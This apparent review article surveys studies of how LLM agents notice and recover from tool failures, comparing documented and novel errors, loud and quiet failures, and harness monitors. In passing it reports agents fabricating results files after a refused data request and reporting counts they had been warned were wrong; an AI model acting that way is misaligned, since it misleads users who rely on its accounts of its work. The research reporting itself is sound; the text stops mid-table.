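# Why LLM agents recover from documented errors better than from novel ones

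## What counts as a documented error and what counts as a novel one

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools (a shell, a web search, a company's database) and reading the results. Tools fail, and much of an agent's usefulness depends on how it responds. People commonly observe that agents tend to recover when their documentation names the error and gives the remedy, and do worse when nobody foresaw the problem. It is less clear how much of this gap the documentation itself causes, because the errors people document also differ in several other ways from the ones they don't.

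### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either requests a tool call or writes a final message to the user. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model writes its final message.

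The model has no direct access to the server or the disk. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) notes that a failed call therefore reaches the model only as text in the history. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) writes the step as $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$. The next action $a_{t+1}$ is drawn from a distribution $\pi$ that depends on the goal $g$ and the record so far, $\tau_{\le t}$, which holds the earlier actions, their results and any reasoning the agent wrote down. Anything that helps the agent recover must therefore be in the text it reads, as documentation is, or in the model's weights, as familiarity from training is.

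Workflow documentation comes in several forms, which enter the model's context at different times. A tool's definition (its name, a description, and the arguments it takes) is there from the start, and developers often condense their API documentation into it. Codex also opens every conversation with instructions for the model, a message about file permissions and network access, and the user's own instructions, which the harness gathers from several places. A team's operating procedures can go in this opening text too. A skill file is a packaged written procedure that enters the context partway through a run, and only if the agent opens it. A runbook is a written procedure for diagnosing and fixing a known kind of incident in a running system. Engineers have usually written runbooks for each other, and one enters the context only if somebody pastes it in or a search tool returns it.

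A documented error is a failure whose signs and remedy are described in documentation the agent can read, whether or not it has read it. The agent may never open the right page. In a very long run, the page may also drop out of the conversation after the agent reads it, because Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. Some error messages include their own remedy, such as "old_string must not be empty". It seems best to count these messages as part of the failure, since they would appear regardless of what the documentation contained.

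### One download, three ways

Suppose an agent has to download a year of daily river levels from a public data service and compute the average for each month.

In the first version, the download call returns status 429, the standard web code for too many requests. The prompt includes the service's API documentation, whose entry for this error gives the limit, 60 requests a minute, and the fix, which is to wait a minute and repeat the same call. The agent does this and gets the file. The error is documented, and it is also transient, meaning that it clears when the call is repeated.

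If we remove the entry and change nothing else, the failure becomes undocumented. The agent still has some relevant knowledge, because rate limits come up often in the programming text that models train on, but training can't supply local details, such as whether the limit applies per minute or per day. General knowledge also doesn't guarantee the right action. Woo and colleagues found that when a transient error stayed in the tool's output message, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

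In the third version, the call succeeds with no error message. The file opens and the columns are right, but the rows stop at 7 September. An agent that doesn't count the rows will report nine monthly averages, the last from a single week, and may not mention that three months are missing. A well-formed result that is wrong or incomplete is a quiet failure. The first two versions are loud failures because the tool returns an explicit error.

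*Tools Fail* (2024) pointed out that most tool-use methods were based on the assumptions that correct inputs guarantee correct outputs and that errors come with a signal. The closest experimental match to the truncated file is in Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), where one kind of fault shifts a returned number by 20% to 60%, drops an element from a list or replaces a field. Agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of those trials, compared with 91.3% when the tool returned an error.

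The first and third versions differ in more than documentation, because the third is also quiet. Labeling them "documented" and "novel" would leave out this other possible reason for the difference in outcome. A quiet failure can be documented, for example with an entry that reads, "Exports stop at 250 rows without warning, so compare the row count with the total and fetch the rest separately." Familiarity is a separate property. A failure is unfamiliar if failures of its kind were rare or absent in the model's training. The truncated file is probably familiar, since programmers have complained about truncated downloads for decades.

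A better candidate is a file from a gauge that the service moved downstream in July without changing its station number. The file is complete and every value is a real measurement, but the values recorded after the move describe a different stretch of river. If the documentation has no remedy for this and the model's training contained little like it, the failure is a novel edge case, which means it is both undocumented and unfamiliar. Novel edge cases can also produce an error message, such as an in-house error code that appears in no public text and has no entry in the agent's documentation.

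| What happens | Remedy in the documentation | Loud or quiet | Familiar from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-limit message, with an entry | yes | loud | yes |
| Rate-limit message, no entry | no | loud | yes |
| File cut at 250 rows, with an entry | yes | quiet | probably |
| File cut at 250 rows, no entry | no | quiet | probably |
| In-house error code, no entry | no | loud | no: novel edge case |
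| Gauge moved, station number kept | no | quiet | probably not: novel edge case |

Anyone can fill in the documentation column by reading the documentation, and the loudness column by reading the tool's output. The last column is partly guesswork, because developers seldom publish their training data. So a claim that an agent failed because the situation was "new" to it is usually weaker than a claim that there was no written remedy.

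An error that is explicit where it occurs can still be hard for the user to notice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a pattern it calls "fail-plausible", based on eight weeks of incidents in one continuously running agent system. An upstream error leaks into the model's context, and the system turns it into coherent but false output.

### From noticing to checking

Between the failure and the repair an agent has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose a remedy, act, and check that the remedy worked. Duan and colleagues give a small example from a web task. At step 3 the agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. It recognises the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens the site to resume the query. (The mistake here is the agent's own, where the river example has a failing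 tool, but the stages are the same.)

Documentation helps more at some stages of recovery than at others. When a failure is loud, the error message makes it easy for the agent to notice, and the entry supplies the diagnosis and the remedy. With the truncated file, the agent's first difficulty is noticing that rows are missing, so an entry that explains how to fetch them is of little use unless it also gives the agent a reason to count the rows.

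Diagnosis is hard because one symptom can have several causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have invented an argument, the outside service may be down, or the service may have sent a malformed reply that nothing on the agent's side validated. The error message may look much the same in each case, but the repair belongs in a different place. In *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a classifier diagnoses the exception as one of 36 types in a taxonomy and selects a predefined handling pattern from a registry.

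Sometimes the correct response to an error is to give up. Woo and colleagues match kinds of error with correct next actions. The agent should repeat the call after a transient error, if repeating is safe, and call again with the value given in the message after a fixable one. When it lacks a permission, it should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single correct response. This complicates the most natural measure of success, the recovery rate, if it means the share of failures after which the agent still reaches the goal. An agent that honestly reports a missing permission scores zero on that measure, as does one that makes up the data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) treats this difference as central, since somebody downstream can still deal with an honest report. It also lists looping on a persistent fault and drifting away from the original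 goal among the ways recovery goes wrong.

A call that times out may still have gone through, so an agent that repeats a payment without checking whether the first one succeeded may pay twice.

Agents don't always pass through the stages in an observable order. Duan and colleagues collected 1,403 errors from recorded runs, and agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help. In 172 of those recoveries, the annotators could find no point at which the agent recognised the error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages to no purpose, then pick the product that meets the requirements. The stages are better read as a list of places where things can go wrong than as a description of what happens inside a model.

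*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), by Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, drew a similar distinction for human operators, between rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. In a familiar situation, an operator recognises a sign and applies a stored rule, learned from experience, instructions or something like a recipe. When no rule fits, the operator has to form an explicit goal and test possible plans against a mental model of how the system works. Rasmussen's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An operator later told Congress that the crew had been looking for the proper procedure, and added, "It has not been written, in fact." James Reason later sorted human errors by the same levels, as Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts, so that misapplying a rule and reasoning badly without one count as different mistakes.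 This distinction resembles the one between documented and undocumented failures, but the resemblance may be limited. Rasmussen's operators switch between ways of using information and can report the rules they follow, whereas a language model computes its next action in the same way whether or not the remedy is in the prompt. We also can't assume that the model has a working model of the system it operates. Its training data describes far more accidents than any operator has read about, so what looks like reasoning from first principles may be a rule learned from some other system.

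### The selection problem

An engineer who documents an error has usually seen it, probably more than once, and knows a fix. Documented errors are therefore mostly frequent, visible and fixable. People also discuss frequent errors in public, so these errors are more likely to appear in an agent's training data. These factors would make documented errors easier to recover from even if no agent ever read the documentation.

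The effect can be large. In an invented example, an agent never uses its documentation and recovers from 80% of loud failures and 40% of quiet ones. Loud and quiet failures are equally common, and the documentation covers four in five of the loud ones and one in five of the quiet ones. Even though the documentation has no effect on recovery, the agent recovers from 72% of documented failures and 48% of undocumented ones, a gap of 24 points.

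Indirect evidence suggests that written records of failures are lopsided. Li and colleagues compared 1,196 failure episodes from public GitHub pages with 397 from the research literature. Failures of outside services and tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes and 2.8% of those from the literature, but they could not distinguish failures that went unreported from failures that never happened. Their data come from bug reports and papers, not documentation, but the people who write documentation presumably learn about failures in much the same way.

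Duan and colleagues looked at runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later met another. The agent recovered from the second error in 76.0% of pairs when both errors were of the same type, and in 47.5% when they were of different types. The earlier recovery, still in the agent's context, may have served as documentation. But we would expect a higher rate for errors of the same type even if the agent learned nothing, because every pair starts with a recovery, so the agent has already fixed an error of that type. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that types of error may differ in difficulty.

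To isolate what documentation does, an experimenter has to hold the failure fixed and vary only the text. If $f$ is a particular failure at a particular step, and $d$ is 1 when the remedy is in the documentation and 0 when it isn't, the quantity of interest is

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid f, d=1) - P(\text{recovery} \mid f, d=0).$$

Comparing errors that happen to have entries with errors that don't gives a different number, because $f$ changes along with $d$.

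Researchers get this kind of control through fault injection. They cause a chosen failure at a chosen step and watch what the agent does. The method comes from dependable computing, and companies also use it to find weak points in live services. Kraishan placed a layer between the agents and the tools of an existing benchmark. In each faulty run, the layer makes one call time out, reports one tool as missing, rejects one argument as if its name had changed, or corrupts one returned value. The fault occurs once and later calls behave normally, so recovery remains possible. Runs without a fault serve as the baseline.

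Kraishan counts a recovery only if every field in the environment's final state matches the state that the same model reached on the same task without a fault. This keeps a model's general weakness at the task out of the result. However, two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the 59.6% recovery rate after a timeout is only slightly below the proper baseline. Selection bias is also still possible. The missing-tool fault occurred only when the agent called that tool, which happened in 71% of the runs, and the analysis includes only those runs.

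Kraishan's main comparison varies the fault. Woo and colleagues instead keep the failure the same and vary the guidance and where it appears, which makes their design the one that bears on documentation. But their guidance states the correct action outright, so the study tests whether a model follows a remedy, not whether it can find one. Neither design can produce a failure that nobody foresaw, because the researcher has to think of a fault in order to inject it. An experimenter can easily keep the remedy out of the agent's documentation. They can also try to invent a fault unlike anything in the agent's training, but it is much harder to verify that they have succeeded.

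## How agents notice that something has failed

An agent that never registers a failure has no reason to look up the remedy. If $n$ stands for the agent noticing, the chance of recovery after a failure is

$$P(\text{recovery}) = P(n)\,P(\text{recovery} \mid n) + P(\text{not } n)\,P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{not } n).$$

A documentation entry that gives an error and its fix mostly raises the chance that an agent recovers once it has noticed the failure. An error message raises the chance that the agent notices at all, even if nobody has documented the failure. An agent that doesn't notice can still reach its goal by luck or because the wrong value never mattered, but an entry about the fix has little effect on how often that happens.

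An error message replaces the result, so the agent has no wrong number to carry into its next step. After a failure with no error message, the agent has a value that looks usable. It can only doubt that value by comparing it with something it already knows, for example that a tank can't hold more fuel than its capacity, or that a list had one more item a moment ago.

### What an error message is worth

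Kraishan scored whether a model noticed a fault separately from whether it recovered. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark whose simulated environments include a file system, a trading interface and the controls of a car. It tested six models in three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted each task twice under each of the four faults and twice with no fault. One pair repeated all its trials with an altered prompt, for a total of 1,920 trials, of which the analysis covers 1,694.

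Kraishan counted an agent as having noticed a problem if its text treated the tool's result as one, so an agent that registered a fault but wrote nothing about it counted as having missed it. Another model made this judgment from the tool call, the result and what the agent said next, without being told whether there had been a fault. This judge agreed with a human coder in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded (a kappa of 0.69, which corrects for chance agreement).

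Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit errors, 58.8% of trials with plausible wrong values, and 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate in faulty runs, some of the apparent detections are false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. Assuming that false alarms occur independently of the fault, we can estimate the genuine detection rates as $(91.3-26.8)/(100-26.8) \approx 88\%$ for explicit errors and $(58.8-26.8)/(100-26.8) \approx 44\%$ for plausible wrong values.

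The three faults that produced error messages called for different responses. An agent can retry after a timeout, but it has to find another way after losing a tool and reformat the call after an argument is renamed. Agents still noticed all three at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the presence of an error message matters more than its content. Timing doesn't explain the gap between timeouts and corrupted values, since both occurred at the same median step.

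| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | +0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | +0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | +1.47 |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% | +1.85 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | +0.56 |

The third column shows Kraishan's recovery rate. Its baseline is 63.3%, the agreement between fault-free runs. Only the missing tool clearly lowers recovery. Kraishan's explanation is that retrying can't restore a lost capability.

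This measure covers only the state of the environment, which makes the corrupted value look almost harmless. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and passes it on to the user, the car is in the same state as it would have been without the fault, so the run counts as recovered. This limitation also makes it hard to tell from this experiment whether noticing a fault leads to recovery. Across all faults, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't. With the type of fault held fixed, noticing was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of recovery. The ratio fell to 1.29 when the model was held fixed too, and Kraishan could not distinguish it from chance.

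Reasoning models noticed failures less often than their non-reasoning versions, even though they deliberate at length before answering. Over 450 matched pairs of trials, they noticed 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, while recovery was about the same. The evidence is weaker than these totals suggest. The difference in noticing is by far the largest for Qwen3 (16.6 points), the Claude difference disappears under another reasonable statistical model, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which never ran. The scoring may also penalize models that do more of their work before they write to the user.

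Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Detection of corrupted values did not improve, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. A short disclaimer had helped in *Tools Fail*, but those models were asked to judge a single output, while Kraishan's had to notice the anomaly in the middle of a task while keeping track of a plan. Kraishan tested the extra line only on the two Claude versions, so the null result applies to one prompt in one model family.

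The models are also small or old by 2026 standards, each run contained only one injected fault, and 27% of trials ended because the agent used up its 15 tool calls.

### Loud and quiet, transient and persistent

Newer and larger models have this problem too. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced the ToolMaze benchmark and tested nine models on it, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. ToolMaze crosses loud and quiet failures with transient and persistent ones, so we can see whether the usefulness of an error message depends on what the agent has to do next.

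The benchmark has 270 simulated tools modelled on real services and 400 tasks that chain them together, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and sending the answer to someone. The simplest tasks have only one possible route. Others offer interchangeable tools or whole alternative chains, and the hardest have several branching points. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of the four kinds of fault, for 2,000 instances. Where several tools could do a step, the fault attaches to the first one the agent calls, so the agent can't avoid it by a lucky choice.

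Zhu and colleagues consider only the runs that encountered the fault, and define the recovery rate as the share of those runs in which the agent made a valid repair. A valid repair could be retrying after a transient fault, taking another path, or stopping if the task had become impossible. Kraishan's definition gives no credit for stopping in that case. The table gives averages over the nine models with a prompt that warned them about failing tools. The quiet row comes from subtracting the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

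| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Quiet | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents recovered more often from loud failures than from silent ones, by 54 percentage points when the failure was transient and 21 when it was persistent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to a floor effect, since agents recovered from only 38.1% of loud persistent faults. Even after seeing such an error, an agent still has to find another route or work out that none exists.

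The gap may overstate how much noticing a failure helps by itself, because ToolMaze's error messages also come close to giving the diagnosis. Transient errors carry messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and persistent ones carry messages such as "Tool Permanently Removed". After a quiet failure, the agent has to work out both that something is wrong and whether a second call would return something better.

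The warning prompt made a large difference to some models. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.25% of tasks when nothing failed and 6.75% under quiet transient faults. With it, Gemini completed 43.25% under the same faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 5.75% to 27.75%, while MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%. The prompt also raised Sonnet's success under loud transient errors from 49% to 75.5%, close to its rate with no fault, so Sonnet evidently could retry but often didn't without the warning.

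This need not contradict Kraishan's null result, because the two prompts differ in substance. Kraishan's line was a general request to check, while the ToolMaze prompt lists what to check (whether fields are present, values reasonable and types right) and includes an instruction to stop and report if no tool can do the step. ToolMaze's quiet faults are also cruder. They include physical impossibilities, irrelevant replies and dates that contradict each other, whereas a number that is 20% too high may look ordinary. A prompt can direct an agent's attention to an absurd value, but it can't help the agent notice a plausible error if the agent has no way of knowing what value to expect.

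Zhu and colleagues call the underlying habit over-trust: the agent takes what a tool returns as fact and builds on it. It isn't clear that larger models will do this less. Among six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in task success in fault-free runs but only 4.88 points in recovery. However, the models came from several developers and differ in much besides size, so the ratio of these slopes is only suggestive.

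An agent can recover from a quiet failure without noticing it if the failure clears by itself. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) ran ToolMaze with a harness that sent every call twice and kept the second reply. When quiet faults affected only the first call, seven open models completed 60.4% of tasks with this harness, compared with 47.6% with the paper's proposed detection system. However, sending every call twice also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, and it doesn't help when a fault persists.

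### Attaching the warning to the result

If agents respond to explicit errors, software could check each result and add an explicit warning when something looks wrong. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built such a system in *Outcome Monitors*. An outcome monitor first learns regularities from runs in which nothing failed, such as a price that is always positive, a city in the reply that matches the city in the request, or a start date that never falls after the end date. Each regularity must have held in every training example where it could apply, and none comes from runs of the task under test. The procedure extracted 15,041 regularities from 400 ordinary workflows in under two seconds, without calling a language model.

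During a run, the monitor compares each tool result with the regularities for that tool. If a result violates one, the agent still receives the original result, along with a note that identifies which one and lists other available tools that could do the step. The agent may act on the note or ignore it.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this on 80 of ToolMaze's harder workflows, all with quiet faults, using two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7 models. The models completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with it. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, went from 5 to 20 completions out of 80. Agents in both conditions had the prompt warning that tools may fail, so the monitor improved results beyond any effect of the warning. Without the monitor, the DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 runs whether or not they were given a budget of 8,192 tokens for reasoning.

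Better detection does not seem to explain the whole improvement. On a fresh set of workflows, Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of recovery tools from the note but left the warning, and completion fell to the level without a monitor. Restoring the list raised it by 11.4 points. Keeping the list but replacing the specific diagnosis with a generic caution made no measurable difference, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. The agents seem to have needed a next step more than an explanation. They switched to one of the listed tools after 48.6% of the notes.

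The monitor therefore succeeded partly because its note gives the agent a remedy, a small piece of workflow documentation, at the moment of failure. A warning without that documentation had no measurable effect. The documentation would have been less useful without a trigger, unless the harness attached it everywhere, which Panthi and Abdelfattah also tried. Attaching the notes only where the monitor had found a violation cut their number from about 600 per model to between 80 and 91, with no detectable loss in completion.

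The monitor helped mostly where the fault would otherwise have stopped the task. In a simulated retail service, when the tool returned an order status outside the permitted set, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without the monitor and 20 of 50 with it. When the tool returned totals that didn't add up, the model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the monitor. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, 25 of 32 tasks were completed in both cases.

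The monitor also does worse on novel failures than on known ones. In an audit on ToolMaze, it flagged 79.6% of quiet faults and raised false alarms on 1.39% of clean results. Panthi and Abdelfattah then made a second set of faults from the production incidents catalogued in *When Errors Become Narratives*. The person who wrote these faults did not know which regularities the monitor could express. On this set, detection fell to about 46%. The monitor caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 in which the corruption was inside plausible text. Because the monitor relies on a list of expected properties, it misses failures that violate none of them. A list of remedies is similarly limited to the failures somebody foresaw.

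### Using a value after a warning

Some wrong results don't violate any of the agent's expectations. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many tumour samples passed quality control, and the service ignores the quality-control condition. It returns the number of all tumour samples, which is a valid integer. Dip and colleagues found that real services often behave like this. They sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, and 11 answered at least one of them with a success code and no warning. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 when the correct answer was 4,225. When asked for more records per page than they allow, 6 of the 14 services that could be tested simply sent fewer.

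Dip and colleagues reproduced such faults in a catalogue of 400 synthetic records. The agent had to count the records that met two or three conditions, but the catalogue returned only the total, so the agent could not inspect individual records. The fault repeated on every call. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. Three of OpenAI's 2026 models did so in 59.0% (GPT-5.6 Luna), 62.3% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 89.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) of runs. Sol was also the most accurate of the three when there was no fault, at 98.6%. This may be because a more capable agent is better at obtaining and reporting whatever number the tool gives it.

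No amount of staring at a single reply would expose these faults. It takes further queries, and the check that Dip and colleagues designed for the harness uses a simple identity. The number of tumour samples that passed, plus the number that didn't, must equal the number of tumour samples:

$$N(A \wedge B) + N(A \wedge \neg B) = N(A).$$

If there are 120 tumour samples and the service ignores the quality-control condition, all three queries return 120, so the two counts that should add up to 120 add up to 240 instead. The harness repeats the test for each condition in the request.

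Outcome monitors were almost no help here. In Dip and colleagues' implementation, the learned regularities fired in 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of clean ones, and 72.2% of answers were wrong. ToolMaze's quiet faults tend to leave something odd in the reply, so its result is consistent with this one.

More surprisingly, agents often reported a faulty result even after they had evidence against it. A second model that saw the results of the identity check flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and passed its verdict to the agent. In 77.4% of the flagged runs, the agent reported the flagged count anyway. The agents had read the warnings. After a plain warning from the harness, the open models' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. By Kraishan's definition, many of these agents would count as having noticed the failure.

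Telling the agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" helped a good deal. With a warning alone, 70.1% of the open models' answers were wrong. Adding this permission reduced that to 18.2%, although the figure ranged from 0% to 59% between models. With the permission but without the evidence from the check, 73.3% were wrong. Among the frontier models, the warning alone reduced Sol's wrong answers to 11.3%, while Terra and Luna were still wrong in 35.9% and 45.1% of runs with both the warning and the permission. When told to perform the check themselves, the three models gave almost no wrong answers under faults, but their average accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they mostly refused to answer.

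Removing the value worked across all the models. Dip and colleagues' system, SilentGuard, accepts only counts that pass the check and withholds any that fail it twice. Wrong answers fell to 1.7% for the open models and at most 1.4% for any frontier model. An ordinary error message has a similar effect because a failed call usually returns no number to report, which may be part of its advantage over a warning.

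This isn't recovery by the usual definition, though. The open models' correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and in nearly all the rest the models said that the count could not be determined. That is better than a wrong number, but the user still has no count. The frontier results come from one company's models, run on a private platform whose logs Dip and colleagues can't release.

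### When the same failure becomes loud

Most of the comparisons so far change the kind of failure as well as how clearly it is announced. A timeout differs from a corrupted number in more ways than having an error message, and ToolMaze's error codes differ from its absurd replies in more ways than that too. We therefore can't treat the size of the gap as the effect of announcing a failure.

In another experiment, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real public services with the name of one filter slightly wrong. If the agent used that name, the service ignored the filter and returned an inflated count. The seven open models answered wrongly in 89.8% of runs and correctly in 3.5%. With the right documentation, they were correct in 92.1%. In a third condition, the documentation was still wrong, but the harness compared each request with the service's published list of parameters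 and returned an error if the name wasn't on it. Wrong answers fell to 21.0%, and correct ones rose to 70.8%, although the task and the service were the same.

The agents' documentation had caused the failure and contained no remedy in either condition. Yet most runs ended with the right count once the harness reported the ignored filter as an error.

This error included the list of permitted parameters, so it too was partly a remedy. Comparing services gives a rough idea of how much the list mattered. For five services, the list contained the correct filter name, and agents under the full SilentGuard system, which includes the parameter check, got 80% to 100% of answers right, up from zero. For the other four, the correct filter had to go inside a search string whose syntax the agent had to find out for itself, and agents got 26% to 63% right, up from 0% to 20%. The services may differ in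 other ways, and each figure comes from only 35 runs, but announcing the failure seems to have helped even where the message didn't contain the answer.

The three GPT-5.6 models showed the same pattern. With SilentGuard, their wrong answers on these services fell from 57.8% to 8.9%, and 90.4% of their answers were correct.

People mostly document the failures they can see, so part of the apparent advantage of documented errors is that they are easier to notice. We can't say how large this part is, because none of these experiments measured what share of real documentation entries describe easily noticed failures.

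## How a written remedy changes what the agent does next

After an agent notices a failure, it has to choose its next action. Without a written remedy, it must work out the cause and then find an action that deals with it. With one, it must recognise which entry matches the failure and follow the instruction. If the entry is right, the chance of a correct next action is roughly

$$P(\text{cause})\,P(\text{action} \mid \text{cause}) \ \text{ without the entry, and } \ P(\text{match})\,P(\text{follow} \mid \text{match}) \ \text{ with it.}$$

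A written remedy helps most when the cause of an error is hard to infer or the fix is hard to guess. It adds little when the agent would have done the same thing anyway. It can do harm if the agent picks the wrong remedy, or if the remedy requires something the agent can't do and the agent misses a fix it would have found by itself.

### Four kinds of error

Woo and colleagues sort tool errors into four kinds and attach one sentence of guidance to three of them.

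| Kind | Example | Correct next action | Gist of the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Service unavailable (status 503) | Repeat the same call, if repeating is safe | The failure is temporary, and a retry should work |
| Fixable | "old_string must not be empty" | Call again with the corrected value | The error contains the correction |
| Unrecoverable | Access refused for lack of a token (status 403) | Stop and tell the user | Neither a retry nor new arguments will help |
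| Ambiguous | Missing file, or a command that exits with an error code | Depends on the situation | None |

Ambiguous errors have no one-sentence remedy because the right action depends on facts outside the error message. If a file is missing, the agent may have mistyped the path and should correct it. An earlier step may have failed to create the file, in which case the agent should rerun that step. Or the user may be wrong that the file exists, in which case the agent should ask. A useful entry would need to be a short procedure with branches, starting with a check such as listing the folder.

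When Woo and colleagues' software can't classify an error, it also treats the error as ambiguous. An error that nobody foresaw therefore usually gets no guidance.

### One sentence of guidance

To measure the effect of such a sentence, Woo and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios around six read-only tools, such as flight status and parcel tracking. In each scenario, a call failed with a transient, fixable or unrecoverable error. They varied whether the model saw the guidance sentence. They also varied whether the error stayed in the tool's output, or whether they deleted the failed call from the history and put the error in a note at the end of the user's message. The table shows how often each model repeated the call after a transient error.

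| Model | Tool output | Tool output and guidance | Note | Note and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

When the error was in the tool output, the sentence greatly changed the behavior of two models but had little effect on three. Its effect was more even on fixable errors. Qwen3-8B went from 2% to 100% correct, and the other four models that had rarely retried all reached at least 87%.

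The note made models retry even when it contained no remedy, so inability was evidently not what had kept them from retrying. But the note also made some of them retry when they shouldn't. After unrecoverable errors, Qwen2.5-7B stopped in every case when the error was in the tool output, but in only 30% of cases when it was in a note. Adding the guidance sentence to the note brought this back to 100%. The sentence seems to help here largely by matching the action to the kind of error, since each model otherwise leans towards either retrying or stopping.

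When a note reported an unrecoverable error, Llama-3.1-8B called the tool again in all 60 cases, even with an explicit instruction not to call any tool. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed call was kept in the history and followed by a new user message.

Woo and colleagues therefore used this arrangement in a second study, which brought the total to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They also tried it at 30 points in real sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent, with one model from each size group. The histories in these sessions were longer and messier. A note that spelled out the correct action raised the share of correct next actions by 34.4 percentage points for both models, but only to 55.6% and 57.8%.

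Because the researchers supplied the matching sentence, all of these scores measure whether the agent follows guidance, not whether it can diagnose the error. In practice, something has to choose the sentence. In a third study, Woo and colleagues gave this job to the software that serves the model. The software searches each error message for phrases such as "rate limit" or "permission denied" and adds the corresponding guidance.

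On explicit errors in ToolMaze, software that attached a sentence of guidance to errors raised success by 14.2 points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 and 70 billion. It attached the right sentence to only 29.8% of these errors, a wrong one to 3.9%, and none to the rest. A version given the exact type of every injected fault raised success by another 17 to 19 points. This suggests that diagnosis limited the gain, although that version also put the guidance in a different place.

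Among the smaller models, nearly all of the gain came from transient faults, where the success rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. Under persistent faults, it rose from 48.3% to 51.0%. ToolMaze's scoring counts a run with a persistent fault as a success if the agent stops calling tools.

On Kraishan's Loud/Quiet tasks, the same software made no measurable difference (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones). It gives no guidance for one of the faults, the missing tool, which is ambiguous, but this can't fully explain the result, because the software did classify the timeouts and renamed arguments, and the version with perfect knowledge of the fault did no better. The models may have had little left to gain, since their final states already matched the reference about 80% of the time after explicit errors, and Kraishan's own agents had recovered from timeouts almost as often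 as they completed fault-free runs.

The guidance also made the agent more honest in a small test with Qwen Code on six programming tasks. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with guidance and never wrote a results file. Without guidance, the two models tested wrote one in 33% and 50% of runs, with made-up contents, since they had received no data.

### Naming the alternatives

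A remedy can narrow the search without giving the answer, as the list of usable tools in Panthi and Abdelfattah's notes did. Ray and Goyal (2026) measured this effect more directly in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*. Their models played 50 short text adventure games. In each game, the model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it. If the plan failed, the model got feedback and tried again, up to four attempts in total.

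One plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. It failed at the second command because the chest was already open. Some models received only the raw message that this command was not admissible. Others were also told where the plan failed and which command was rejected. A third group received all of this and up to 12 commands that would have been valid at that point.

| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
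|---|---|---|
| Raw message | 14 of 50 solved | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
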